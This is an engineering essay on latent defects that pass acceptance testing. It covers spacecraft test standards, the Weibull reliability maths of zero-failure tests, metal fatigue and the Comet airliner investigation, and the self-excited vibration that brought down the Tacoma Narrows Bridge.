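# Dormant physical defects in spacecraft and infrastructure: why they pass acceptance and are hard to trace to the designer

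## What a dormant defect is, and where testing stops

A dormant defect is a weakness that a structure or machine already has when its owner accepts it, but that causes no failure until later conditions act on it. Engineers and lawyers more often call it a latent defect. A bridge may carry traffic for forty years, or a satellite may pass every ground test and work for months in orbit, before a flaw present from the first day ends its service. Engineers began to study the problem in earnest in the 1840s, after railway axles broke under loads they had carried many thousands of times. They have since found it in airliners, bridges, tall buildings and spacecraft.

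A bad solder joint or a missing bolt is a workmanship defect and affects one unit, whereas a design defect is in the drawing and so appears in every unit built correctly from it. An inspector who compares a unit with its drawing will notice a missing bolt, but won't notice that the drawing specifies too few bolts.

The trigger is the accumulated damage, environment or load that turns a latent defect into a failure. Five kinds matter most. Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. Resonance is large vibration caused by a periodic force near a structure's natural frequency, the frequency at which it vibrates freely after being disturbed. Thermal cycling, which is repeated heating and cooling, strains joined materials that expand by different amounts. Corrosion thins metal and can also crack it if it is under steady tension. A rare combination of loads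 can make a structure fail even if it could bear each load separately.

A flaw is a latent defect in this sense only if it can grow to failure within the intended service. "All structural materials contain defects such as inclusions, porosity, and cracks," according to NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021), the guide Goddard's satellite projects use to plan their tests. Goddard calls a part "safe-life" if the largest flaw that inspectors could have missed would not grow to failure during the mission. Ordinary ageing is not a defect either. A battery rated for ten years may fade after that without being defective, but if it fades after three, it probably has a defect.

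The evaluation horizon is the point after which nobody gathers more evidence for the decision to accept a design. For a Goddard satellite, this is the flight readiness review, close to launch, for which the project completes its last pre-launch verification report. For a single component, it usually comes earlier, because the acceptance test is normally the basis for delivery under the contract. Engineers keep learning about the object afterwards, from telemetry or inspection. What they learn may lead to a repair or a better successor, but it comes too late to inform the decision to accept.

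### Qualification and acceptance

Engineers run two kinds of test before the horizon. A qualification test checks the design by exposing a representative article to levels above those expected in service, to show that the design has margin, meaning strength or life beyond what its expected loads require. An acceptance test checks each delivered unit, mainly to find faults of workmanship. For example, according to Mobility Engineering's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines*, after a rocket engine design has completed qualification, the maker still fires each flight engine before it goes on a vehicle.

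The US Air Force's *Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage and Space Vehicles* (2014), better known as SMC-S-016, sets a baseline in which the contractor tests dedicated hardware to qualification levels and then puts the flight hardware through acceptance tests. Goddard, which often builds only one satellite of a kind, normally tests a single "protoflight" unit at qualification levels for the shorter acceptance durations, and then flies it. The European standards body for space, ECSS, provides for qualification, flight and protoflight models.

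NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's recommended levels show how the three programmes differ. The limit load, or limit level, is the highest the project expects in flight.

| | Prototype, which never flies | Protoflight unit | Acceptance of a qualified design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural load | 1.25 × limit load | 1.25 × limit load | 1.0 × limit load |
| Random vibration | limit level + 3 dB, 2 minutes per axis | limit level + 3 dB, 1 minute per axis | limit level, 1 minute per axis |
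| Sine vibration, swept through the frequencies | 1.25 × limit level, 2 octaves per minute | 1.25 × limit level, 4 octaves per minute | limit level, 4 octaves per minute |
| Temperature in vacuum | 10 °C beyond the predicted extremes | 10 °C beyond | 5 °C beyond |

The qualification margin of three decibels doubles the vibration power. A margin this large is needed because the limit is itself an estimate. For structural loads, Goddard sets the limit at a level that a flight has at least a 97.72% chance of not exceeding, with 50% confidence in the estimate. If the estimate is right and the chance is exactly 97.72%, about one flight in 44 will exceed the limit.

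Almost all of this margin is in the severity of the test rather than its length. Qualification will probably reveal a design defect that appears under high load, but it will miss one that takes ten thousand hours to appear. Acceptance testing will miss it too, because each unit matches its drawing and the loads are milder than those the qualification article survived. The Air Force lists the "elimination of latent defects" among the aims of its standard. *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles* (Welch and McCarthy, 2020) refers more cautiously to their "identification".

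### Three ways a sound-looking test misses a defect

The simplest way for a dormant defect to pass a test is for the test to end too early. Goddard's guideline for flight electronics is 1,000 hours of running time before launch, the last 350 of them without a failure, including 100 hours at the hot extreme and 100 at the cold. On a five-year mission, 1,000 hours is a little over 2% of the service life. According to the guide, protoflight testing cannot demonstrate lifetime at all, because the tested hardware then flies, and a full life test would use up the life the mission needs. To demonstrate a lifetime, a project must build a prototype and expose it to vibration and noise for at least four times the flight hardware's intended life. For mechanisms that move repeatedly, such as bearings and motors, the minimum is two mission lives without failure.

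A test may also be long enough but use the wrong regime. The regime is the combination of load, rate, temperature, environment and duration, and a change in any of these can suppress the failure that the engineers are looking for. In a bearing at low speed, for example, the lubricant film is too thin to keep the metal surfaces fully apart, and the bearing slowly wears. At high speed the film carries the load, wear nearly stops, and fatigue of the material becomes the likely cause of failure. An engineer who speeds up a life test to save months may therefore prevent the wear that would have ended the bearing's life, and count many successful turns that are no evidence of how long it will last in orbit. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center does not allow life tests to change the lubrication in this way. It also warns that gravity can make lubricant puddle at the bottom of a bearing on the ground,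 and that dry nitrogen, a cheap substitute for vacuum, can change a lubricant's behavior in unexpected ways.

A test can apply the wrong conditions even when its instrument readings are correct. Some laboratories run acoustic tests with banks of loudspeakers around the spacecraft instead of in the traditional reverberant chamber. Goddard found that the sound field and the hardware's measured response could differ significantly between the two methods even when the control microphones stayed within tolerance, with too little energy in some frequency bands and too much in others. When a test combines mechanical and thermal loads, engineers can multiply the mechanical load by 1.25, but they usually cannot get the same factor on thermal stress by exposing the hardware to its qualification temperatures, so only the mechanical load has extra margin. In a recent case of testing under the wrong conditions,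 the heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule lost material in flight after ground tests at heating rates unlike those of its actual re-entry.

Finally, a test can miss a defect because the test article differs from the product. Goddard wants a life-test mechanism to be as nearly identical to the flight mechanism as possible, preferably a flight spare or the qualification unit. It lists details that builders tend to overlook: how they mount the mechanism, how tightly they clamp the bearings, where the cables run, and how they attach the thermal blankets. Such differences may even make the design look better than it is. The test cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner, had taken a heavier proof load than the production aircraft, which lengthened the test cabin's fatigue life.

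Most often the differing article is an older product. Engineers call a design's record of earlier tests and flights its heritage, and they use it to justify testing less. Goddard advises caution here, since new assembly staff, altered processes or well-meant improvements can each change the result of a life test, and the old tests may never have covered the new environment. Welch and McCarthy give conditions under which a maker of electronic units may claim heritage:

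- The earlier units were representative flight articles, and they met environments at least as severe and as long as those now intended.
- The same manufacturer builds the new units in the same facility, with identical tools, processes, quality control and staff training, and without a gap that breaks continuity of production.
- The new unit does a similar job, and its operating life is no longer than that of the old ones.
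- The specifications, drawings, test reports, waivers and flight history of the earlier units are available.

A maker who meets the conditions may cut acceptance testing to as few as 10 thermal cycles, three of them in vacuum. Welch and McCarthy do not allow this cut if the failure rate of the earlier units increases with time. They never allow cuts to qualification testing, because a change large enough to need requalification means that the old record no longer describes the new unit.

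### Failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise

How much an early end to testing matters depends on how the failure rate changes with age. The failure rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a unit which has survived so far will now fail. Reliability engineers commonly describe it with a distribution that bears the name of the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, in which the share of units still working at time *t* is

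$$R(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}$$

and the failure rate is

$$h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta-1}.$$

The scale parameter η is the time by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape parameter β determines how the failure rate changes with age.

If β is below 1, the failure rate falls over time because the weak units fail early and leave a stronger population behind. Workmanship faults usually follow this pattern, so makers run units for a while before delivery to catch the early failures. The Air Force's burn-in for electronics lasts 200 hours. Goddard runs moving assemblies for at least 50 hours, or for a set number of cycles, mainly to bring out material and workmanship defects that appear early in life. If β equals 1, the rate is constant, so an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This happens, for example, when failures come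 from random outside shocks. If β is above 1, the rate rises because damage accumulates. This is the pattern for fatigue, wear, many forms of corrosion, and most of the latent defects that matter for long-lived structures.

With β = 3 the failure rate grows as the square of time, so it is a hundred times higher at the end of the service life than at a tenth of it. Suppose a design is so bad that half of all units will fail within their service life. Each unit still has a 99.93% chance of surviving a test that lasts a tenth of that life, and a hundred units would all survive the test about 93 times in 100. Burn-in does not help against a defect like this, and may use up a little of the unit's life.

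### What a test without failures proves

Engineers often plan a test in which they hope to see no failures, and then ask how many units they need. Let *R* be the reliability that they require over one service life, *C* the confidence they want in that figure, and *k* the length of the test divided by the service life. If the true reliability over one life is exactly *R*, the Weibull distribution gives each unit a chance of $R^{k^{\beta}}$ of surviving for *k* lives. The chance that all *n* units survive is then $R^{nk^{\beta}}$. For the result to mean anything, a design that only just falls short of the requirement must be unlikely to pass by luck, so the engineers set this chance at no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

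$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{k^{\beta}\,\ln R}.$$

Take a required reliability of 0.99 and a confidence of 0.90. A test of one full life for each unit needs 230 units, all of which must survive. If β = 3 and each test lasts two lives, 29 units are enough. If β = 3 and each test lasts a tenth of a life, the number is about 229,000. Other values of β change the picture:

| Length of each test | β = 0.5 (falling rate) | β = 1 (constant rate) | β = 3 (rising rate) |
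|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of a life | 725 units | 2,292 units | 229,106 units |
| One life | 230 units | 230 units | 230 units |
| Two lives | 163 units | 115 units | 29 units |

Short tests are worst at catching the defects that take longest to appear, so testing beyond one service life is especially useful for them. This helps to explain why Goddard asks for tests that last multiples of the service life. The formula also gives the reliability shown by a single surviving unit. With β = 3 and 90% confidence, one unit that runs for two lives demonstrates a reliability of only about 75%. Running it for four lives raises that to about 96%, and reaching 99% would take a little over six. Goddard recommends going beyond two lives where time permits, because projects usually have few units to spare for life tests.

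The formula assumes β is known, but before anything has failed, engineers have to borrow it from similar parts or materials. If they assume β = 3 and test 29 units for two lives, but the true value is 1, their confidence is about 44% instead of 90%.

The formula also assumes that the test excites the failure mode. If a bearing wears only at low speed and the test runs at high speed, the effective test time for wear is zero, and no number of units is enough. Accelerated tests therefore need care. Goddard lets a project shorten the life test for solar arrays and antennas, which thermal cycling can fatigue, by widening the temperature range of each cycle, if stress analysis shows that this introduces no unrealistic failure modes. That analysis depends on engineers having already thought of the right failure mode.

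### Whether anyone could have found it, who introduced it, and whether they knew

After a failure, people tend to treat these as one question, but each requires different evidence, and answering one settles little about the others.

Whether anyone could have found a defect before acceptance depends on engineering, cost and what was known at the time. If a test would have needed 229,000 units to reveal the defect, that test was impractical, but a longer test of 29 units or a better calculation might have exposed it. Engineers also cannot test for a mechanism that nobody has yet recognised.

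Investigators use records to determine who introduced a dormant defect. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center has its projects maintain a matrix that links every requirement to the method and result of its verification, report every failure, and retain the procedures and data of each test. With these files, an investigator can often find the drawing or process change that introduced the weakness, and may also find who decided to test less. Goddard lets the project manager decide how to apply its guidelines, and the Air Force allows its requirements to be tailored but wants a stated rationale for each change. A manager's decision to drop a test that would have caught a designer's mistake is separate from the mistake itself, and perhaps years apart from it.

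Attributing a failure means establishing which decision caused it, who made that decision, and whether it was error, negligence or intent. The broken part is mainly evidence of which decision caused the failure, since its fracture surface can show an investigator where a crack began and how it grew. Whether the designer knew about the flaw is the hardest to establish, because an oversight, a careless shortcut and a deliberate flaw can all leave the same crack in the same part. To learn whether the designer had checked the stress where the crack began, and how he or she interpreted the result, the investigator needs calculations, correspondence or testimony, and much of that may be gone thirty years after acceptance.

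## Metal fatigue: from railway axles to the Comet, 1842–1956

On 8 May 1842, crowds left Versailles for Paris after a fountain display for the French king's birthday. One train was so long that it needed two locomotives. An axle on the leading locomotive broke at speed, the locomotive dropped to the ground, and the second ran up on top of it, according to an account by the railway writer Charles Francis Adams, hosted by LitRes. At least 55 passengers died, according to Kiel University's *Fatigue*. Axles were also breaking without warning on other railways.

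Iron consists of crystals from the moment it solidifies, but many engineers of the time believed that it "crystallised" in use. Good wrought iron that tears in a single pull has a stringy, fibrous fracture, whereas a broken axle often had a flat, grainy one, so years of jolting seemed to have turned the fibres into crystals. In fact, a slowly growing crack leaves the flat surface. American Scientist's *Why Things Break* (2007) recounts that in 1843 the Scottish engineer William Rankine, then in his early twenties, presented a paper on broken axles to the Institution of Civil Engineers. He pointed to cracks that grew under repeated loading, and to stress concentration, the local rise in stress (force per unit area) at a hole, notch or sharp change of shape.

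### Wöhler's tests and the stress–life curve

The German railway engineer August Wöhler turned these observations into measurements. Joining a commission on the causes of railway wrecks led him to study axles, according to ASTM's *Section I—Introduction* (1949). In the 1850s and 1860s he built machines that bent or twisted iron and steel specimens back and forth, in some cases millions of times. He found that specimens survived fewer cycles at higher stress. WMT&R's *History of Fatigue Testing* reports that by 1870 he had also concluded that the range of stress in each cycle matters more than the peak stress.

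Engineers present such results as a stress–life curve, also called an S–N or Wöhler curve. They make several identical specimens and load each at a different stress amplitude, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. They keep the mean stress the same throughout and count the cycles to failure. In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin used Wöhler's data to show that part of the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, according to Gear Solutions' *History of Bending Fatigue, Part I*. His result can be written as

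$$N = C\,S^{-m},$$

where *N* is the number of cycles to failure, *S* is the stress amplitude, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers fit to the tests. If *m* is 5, doubling the stress divides the life by 32, and a stress only 10% higher than the designer expected costs well over a third of the life.

Wöhler found that steel specimens seemed to last indefinitely below a certain stress, now called the fatigue limit. Aluminium alloys generally have no such limit, so an aluminium aircraft has a finite fatigue life even at low stresses, although that life may be much longer than anyone needs.

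The curve is also less precise than it looks. Nominally identical parts fail after very different numbers of cycles, because sheet thickness varies slightly and each rivet or bolt hole raises the stress by a different amount. Engineers call this variation scatter. For aircraft structures under high stress, the longest life is at least nine times the shortest, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). If the curve runs through the middle of the results, about half the parts will fail earlier than it predicts. An engineer cannot tell from a single test whether the specimen was one of the weaker or stronger ones.

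### Miner's rule

Wöhler's method gives the life under cycles of one size, but a bridge or a wing meets many sizes. The usual way of adding them up is Miner's rule, after the American engineer Milton Miner, who published it in 1945. It assumes that each cycle uses up a fixed fraction of the life. If a part would last *N* cycles at a given stress, then *n* cycles at that stress use up *n*/*N* of its life, and the part fails when the fractions from all stress levels add up to one:

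$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i} = 1.$$

Suppose a part meets 10,000 small cycles a year and would survive 1,000,000 of them. It also meets 100 large cycles a year and would survive 5,000 of those. The small cycles use up 0.01 of its life each year and the large ones 0.02, so the yearly damage is 0.03 and the part fails after about 33 years. The large cycles are only about 1% of the total but cause two-thirds of the damage. If *m* is 5, they are only about 2.9 times as severe as the small ones. An engineer who left the large cycles out of a test would predict a life of 100 years.

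Miner's rule is imprecise because *N* is only a typical value from scattered test results. It also counts cycles below the fatigue limit as harmless, although they may lengthen a crack that larger loads have already started. Its most serious fault is that it ignores the order of the loads. On a smooth specimen, a few large cycles at the start may begin a crack that small cycles then extend, so the part fails before the sum reaches one. At a notch or hole, a large pull can instead lengthen the fatigue life. Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* describes a case in which occasional overloads quadrupled the fatigue life, whereas Miner's rule would have counted each overload as extra damage.

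### The Comet's tests before the losses

The British firm de Havilland designed the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners of the time. Passengers need a pressurised cabin at that height, so the skin stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent, and each flight was one fatigue cycle. The working pressure difference, which the engineers called *P*, was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than usual.

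British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ *P*, and allowed the material to reach its ultimate strength at 2 *P*. De Havilland designed for 2½ *P* and tested to 2 *P*. The firm believed that a cabin that survived 2 *P* undamaged would not fail from fatigue at *P*, and the Air Registration Board, which recommended aircraft for certification, agreed. But a static test covers only the far left of the stress–life curve, where one load breaks the part. Two structures with the same static strength may have very different fatigue lives at lower stress.

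De Havilland built a 26-foot front section and a 24-foot centre section of the cabin for testing. It pressurised the front section to between *P* and 2*P* about 30 times, and to slightly more than *P* another 2,000 times. These were tests of strength, but they also made the firm more confident about fatigue. The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952.

In mid-1953, British engineers began to doubt that static strength was enough. That June, the Air Registration Board proposed that cabins should withstand 15,000 cycles at somewhat above working pressure, with the extra pressure allowing for scatter. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights. De Havilland went back to the same front section and applied *P* about 16,000 more times, until a fatigue crack spread from a small defect at the corner of a window. Including the first 2,000 cycles, the section had lasted about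 18,000. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives its life as 16,000, which leaves out those earlier cycles.

The target was 10,000 flights, or about ten years of service, so the result seemed to leave ample margin. Robert Harper, the firm's chief structural engineer, knew that the earlier overloads might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles were enough to allow for that. The court of inquiry later accepted his judgement as reasonable.

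Even without the overloads, testing one specimen would have given weaker evidence of the fleet's safety than it seemed to. If the section were nine times as durable as the weakest cabin in the fleet, that cabin would last only 2,000 flights. Under the Weibull formula for tests without failures, one unit that lasts 1.8 service lives demonstrates a reliability of only about 67%, assuming a shape parameter of 3 and 90% confidence.

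### Losses at 1,290 and 900 flights

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, about 20 minutes after leaving Rome, and all 35 people on board died. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Its operator, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board considered fire the most likely cause. They also suspected fatigue in the wing, where cracks had recently appeared in a test, but not in the cabin, because 18,000 test cycles seemed to have ruled out fatigue there.

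Flights resumed on 23 March after many modifications, none of them to the basic cabin structure. Sixteen days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. The aircraft had made 900 pressurised flights. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

A third Comet had crashed in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953. Some later writers, including Kobayashi and Terada, also attribute that loss to fatigue. The Indian inquiry blamed overstress in the storm, and the British court saw no sufficient reason to disagree.

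### The water tank at Farnborough

Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a complete cabin to failure under repeated pressure. His staff used G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They placed it in a tank, filled both cabin and tank with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. The water outside supported the weight of the water inside. Water hardly compresses, so it releases little energy when a cabin bursts. Compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence.

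In each simulated flight, the engineers raised the cabin to working pressure and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 flights, they also raised the pressure to 11 psi, 1⅓ times working pressure. The cabin failed after 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 including its earlier real flights. The failure started at a corner of the forward escape hatch on the left side. It happened during one of the 11 psi tests, but the investigators thought a few more ordinary cycles would also have caused it. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the fracture, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before it spread suddenly.

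Percy Walker, who led the establishment's structures department, estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank test corresponded to about 2,500 in service. The test left out engine vibration, rough airflow, and take-off and landing loads, all of which shorten fatigue life.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought that if about 3,000 flights was a fair average life, two other cabins were unlikely to both fail at about 1,000. Walker answered that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights differ by a factor of just over three, well within the normal scatter, and that nobody could know whether G-ALYU was typical. Walker's argument was stronger, but scatter shows only that fatigue could have destroyed both aircraft.

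The Elba wreckage supplied stronger evidence. The investigators worked out where pieces of a bursting cabin would have fallen, and an Italian fishing boat trawling a new area brought up a piece of the roof with two small windows over the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation instrument. Metallurgists found fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner of the rear window, and the directions of the tears showed that the break-up had begun around that window. Marks on the wings showed that they were still intact when pieces of the cabin hit them.

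The sea at the site of the Naples crash was about 3,300 feet deep, and investigators recovered very little wreckage. The Farnborough engineers therefore formed no definite opinion on the cause, but noted that the explanation for the Elba crash seemed to fit.

### How a strength test lengthened the fatigue life

After the first tank failure, engineers at Farnborough fixed strain gauges, which measure small changes in length, near the corners of the windows. From the readings they estimated a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin under working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin near the corner, so the two figures are compatible.

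The manufacturer had a good objection to the new estimate. At 2 *P* a stress of 43,000 psi should have become 86,000 psi, about 30% above the metal's ultimate strength of 65,000 psi, and yet the front section had survived 2 *P*. The explanation is that stress rises in proportion to pressure only while the metal is elastic, meaning that it springs back fully when the load is removed. Beyond that point it yields, or stretches permanently. In the front section, this had the following consequences:

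1. Under working pressure, the corners of the cut-outs (the openings for windows and hatches) carried two to three times the stress of most of the skin. The specification for one version of the alloy required it to withstand only about 44,800 psi before it took a permanent stretch of 0.1%, so the most highly stressed points may already have been close to yielding.
2. As the pressure rose towards 2 *P*, the metal at these points yielded without cracking and shed some of its load onto the metal around it. Most of the skin stayed elastic.
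3. When the engineers released the pressure, the elastic skin shrank back to its original size. The stretched metal at the corners was now slightly too long for its place, and the surrounding skin squeezed it into compression. This compression remained with no pressure in the cabin.
4. At the next ordinary pressurisation, the pull first had to cancel the compression before it could put the corner into tension. If the remaining compression was 15,000 psi, for example, the stress would run from −15,000 to 28,000 psi in each cycle instead of from 0 to 43,000 psi.
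5. The range of stress was the same as before, but its mean and its peak were lower. Fatigue cracks grow mainly while tension holds them open, so they started later and grew more slowly.

Wöhler was right that the stress range is important, but the mean stress matters too. Engineers had long drawn "constant life" diagrams, some based on Wöhler's own data, to show which combinations of mean and alternating stress give the same life (Sendeckyj, 2001, *Constant life diagrams*). Some manufacturers deliberately overloaded parts to improve their resistance to fatigue. In the Comet's case, the overload changed a test specimen that was supposed to represent a fleet that was never overloaded. It stretched the section permanently, but too little for an inspector to see.

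The court, advised by three technical assessors, said this explanation could not be proved directly but was at least a partial one. The front section also differed from a real cabin in having fewer windows and a stiff bulkhead across its open end, close to the windows in question. The assessors could not say whether the bulkhead made the structure stronger or weaker. De Havilland had applied no wing loads to the section.

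A later experiment gives some idea of how much the wing loads mattered. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports a test of another Comet, G-ALYR, under pressure alone and without the heavy overloads. G-ALYR lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU before its first failure, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast.

| Cabin | Loads | Pressure cycles | Where the failure began |
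|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Pressure only, after loads of up to 2 *P* | About 18,000 | Corner of a cabin window |
| G-ALYR, tank test | Pressure only | 6,042, when engineers repaired the first dangerous crack | Rivet hole at a cabin window |
| G-ALYU, service and tank test | Flights, then pressure and wing loads with occasional 1⅓ *P* | 3,060 | Corner of the forward escape hatch |
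| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | Passenger service | 1,290 | Near the rear direction-finder window |
| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | Passenger service | 900 | Unknown |

The missing wing loads may explain a factor of about two in the roughly sixfold difference between 3,060 and 18,000 cycles. The remaining factor of about three would come from the overloads, the bulkhead and scatter, but there are too few specimens to separate these effects. Scatter and harsher service loads are a more likely reason that G-ALYU outlasted the two lost aircraft than its proof tests at 1⅓ *P*, the explanation Kobayashi and Terada suggest, because both lost aircraft had also been tested to 11 psi in the months before they crashed.

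### More than square windows

The Comet's passenger windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with corners rounded to a radius of three inches, according to Atkinson and colleagues. The escape hatches had four-inch corners. The popular account still blames the crashes on square windows, and FAA's history puts most of the blame on their "squarish" shape. The shape did contribute, since stress concentrates at a tight corner, but investigators did not trace either crash to a passenger window, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out. The oval windows of later Comets may have encouraged the square-window story.

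The fastener holes were at least as important as the corners. All 16 corner cracks that Atkinson and colleagues found in G-ALYR began at rivet holes, not at the edge of an opening. The stress at the outer row of rivets was about half that at the edge, but each hole had a countersink, a conical recess that lets the rivet head lie flush with the skin. The sharp edge of such a hole could perhaps triple the local stress. The rivets held reinforcement around the opening, so the attempt to strengthen the corner had introduced a new weak point.

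*Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the countersink for a bolt had left a knife-edge in the thin skin at the probable origin of the Elba failure. A gap in the frame beneath, where a lengthwise stiffener passed through, raised the stress at the same bolt. The skin also bent outwards around the openings, which probably made the stress on its inner face higher than the outside gauges recorded. Designers of the time did not include this bending in their calculations.

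The court therefore blamed the high general level of stress around the cut-outs, which left no margin for the small local increases found in any riveted structure. One metallurgist told the inquiry that, at that level, even a mild extra concentration of stress would start a crack. Either rounder windows or thicker skin would have lowered the stress, and de Havilland proposed both thicker skin and redesigned openings for future Comets.

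### The rule on unused test cabins

In November 1954, while the inquiry was still sitting, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require fatigue tests of complete cabins. It expected manufacturers to provide at least two airframes of each prototype, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. A British requirement dated 1 July 1956, quoted by the FAA, addressed de Havilland's mistake by calling for repeated loading of "a complete pressure cabin which has not been used previously for strength test work". This meant that a static test could no longer alter the specimen used to demonstrate fatigue life. The engineer Les Bent notes in *Testing the Comet* that aircraft makers still use separate articles for static and fatigue tests.

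The new rule made the predicted life more reliable, but fatigue lives still varied, and a single test specimen could be stronger than the aircraft in service. Inspection offered only limited protection. When a crack in G-ALYR was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the fatigue life at that location had been used up, and Atkinson and colleagues found cracks that small only because they had removed the paint and knew where to look. In one case, a crack grew from about seven inches to about 12 feet in a single pressure cycle.

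Before the late 1950s, designers relied on "safe life", which meant estimating how long a structure would last without significant cracks and retiring it before then. Airliner designers then added "fail-safe" requirements, as Wanhill and colleagues describe. A fail-safe structure has several load paths, so it can lose one member, or carry a crack large enough to find easily, and still hold together until an inspection. Its safety therefore depends less on predicting fatigue life exactly, but still depends on inspectors finding the damage in time.

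## Vibration in finished bridges and rockets, 1940–2025

The engineers at Farnborough could reproduce a Comet's flights in a water tank because the pressure in a cabin does not depend on how the cabin moves. Vibration is often harder to reproduce. Wind, walking crowds and rocket engines can exert forces that depend on how the structure moves, and these forces may appear only when the complete structure is in its real surroundings.

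### Resonance and self-excited vibration

The simplest model of a vibrating structure is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *K*, with a damping coefficient *c* for the friction that drains energy from the motion. If *x* is the displacement and *F* the outside force, then

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + Kx = F(t),$$

where one dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. With little damping, the natural frequency is very nearly $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{K/m}$ cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Engineers usually state damping as a percentage of critical damping, the amount that just stops the mass from swinging back and forth. Steel footbridges have very little. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, cite a measured value of 0.4% for a new one.

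In resonance, an outside force pushes in time with a structure's motion, and the swing grows until damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the force supplies. At 1% damping, the swing reaches 50 times the displacement that a steady force of the same strength would cause.

Self-excited vibration needs no rhythm in the outside source. A violinist pulls the bow steadily and the string vibrates, to use an example from Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*. Suppose that the force is proportional to the structure's velocity, $F = a\dot{x}$, so that it always pushes the way the structure is already moving. Then

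$$m\ddot{x} + (c-a)\dot{x} + Kx = 0.$$

The force acts as negative damping. While *a* is smaller than *c*, motion still dies away, but more slowly. Once *a* exceeds *c*, total damping is negative, and even a tiny motion grows in proportion to $e^{(a-c)t/2m}$. At a total damping of −1% of critical, the motion doubles about every 11 cycles until some other effect limits it or the structure breaks.

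A vibration test on a component can easily miss vibration that depends on feedback, because the shaker applies the vibration its operators chose regardless of how the component responds. The test may also show an ordinary resonance at the wrong frequency, because a component's natural frequency depends on how stiffly the surrounding structure holds it.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Clark Eldridge's original design had trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. Leon Moisseiff replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, which helped to cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million, according to the engineering magazine Structure. He relied on deflection theory, a common method for suspension bridges at the time. The weight of the deck pulls the cables taut, and this tension resists changes in their shape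 when a load passes. Moisseiff concluded that deep trusses would add little stiffness, and designed the girders to resist the sideways force of the wind.

The bridge was designed for winds of 120 miles per hour, but the theory treated wind as a steady load and left out the motion it might cause. Moisseiff also took the theory further than other designers had. The bridge's ratio of span to girder depth was more than twice that of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its centre span weighed less than a third as much.

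The deck moved up and down while workers were still building it. Observers later recorded an amplitude of 48 inches in a wind of 3 to 4 miles per hour, but the bridge sometimes stayed still in winds of up to 35. Engineers tied down the girders, added inclined stays and installed hydraulic dampers, with little success. Burt Farquharson of the University of Washington tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended curved shields to streamline the girders. The bridge authority approved them in early November, just before the collapse.

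On the last morning, the centre span was rippling at about 37 cycles a minute in a wind of 42 miles per hour. At about 10 o'clock it suddenly began to twist, at 14 cycles a minute. The two halves turned in opposite directions, and the roadway tilted by as much as 45 degrees. About an hour later a 600-foot section fell, and the rest of the centre span soon followed.

Many physics textbooks have called this resonance. Wind does have a possible source of rhythm, since it sheds vortices alternately from the two edges of a blunt object. Their frequency is

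$$f = \frac{S\,U}{D},$$

where *U* is the wind speed, *D* is the depth of the object and *S*, the Strouhal number, was about 0.11 for this deck. A wind of 42 miles per hour on 8-foot girders gives a little under 1 Hz, about four times the twisting frequency. Vortices may explain some of the earlier vertical motion, but they had the wrong rhythm to cause the collapse.

Flutter, a self-excited vibration that draws its energy from a steady airflow, fits the evidence better. In wind-tunnel tests after the collapse, the damping due to the wind changed from positive to negative at a critical speed. As Green and Unruh point out, it became steadily more negative above that speed, whereas a resonance would have faded once the wind speed moved away from the one that excited it.

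Green and Unruh also describe a partial physical explanation by Larsen. Each time the twisting deck passes through level, a new vortex forms at its windward edge and drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed. The low pressure in the vortex pulls on the deck. In a slow wind, the vortex takes longer than one twist to cross and its pull on balance opposes the motion, but in a faster wind it crosses sooner and adds energy to the motion. For a deck with girders 39 feet apart that twists 14 times a minute, the critical wind speed in Larsen's model is about 22 to 25 miles per hour.

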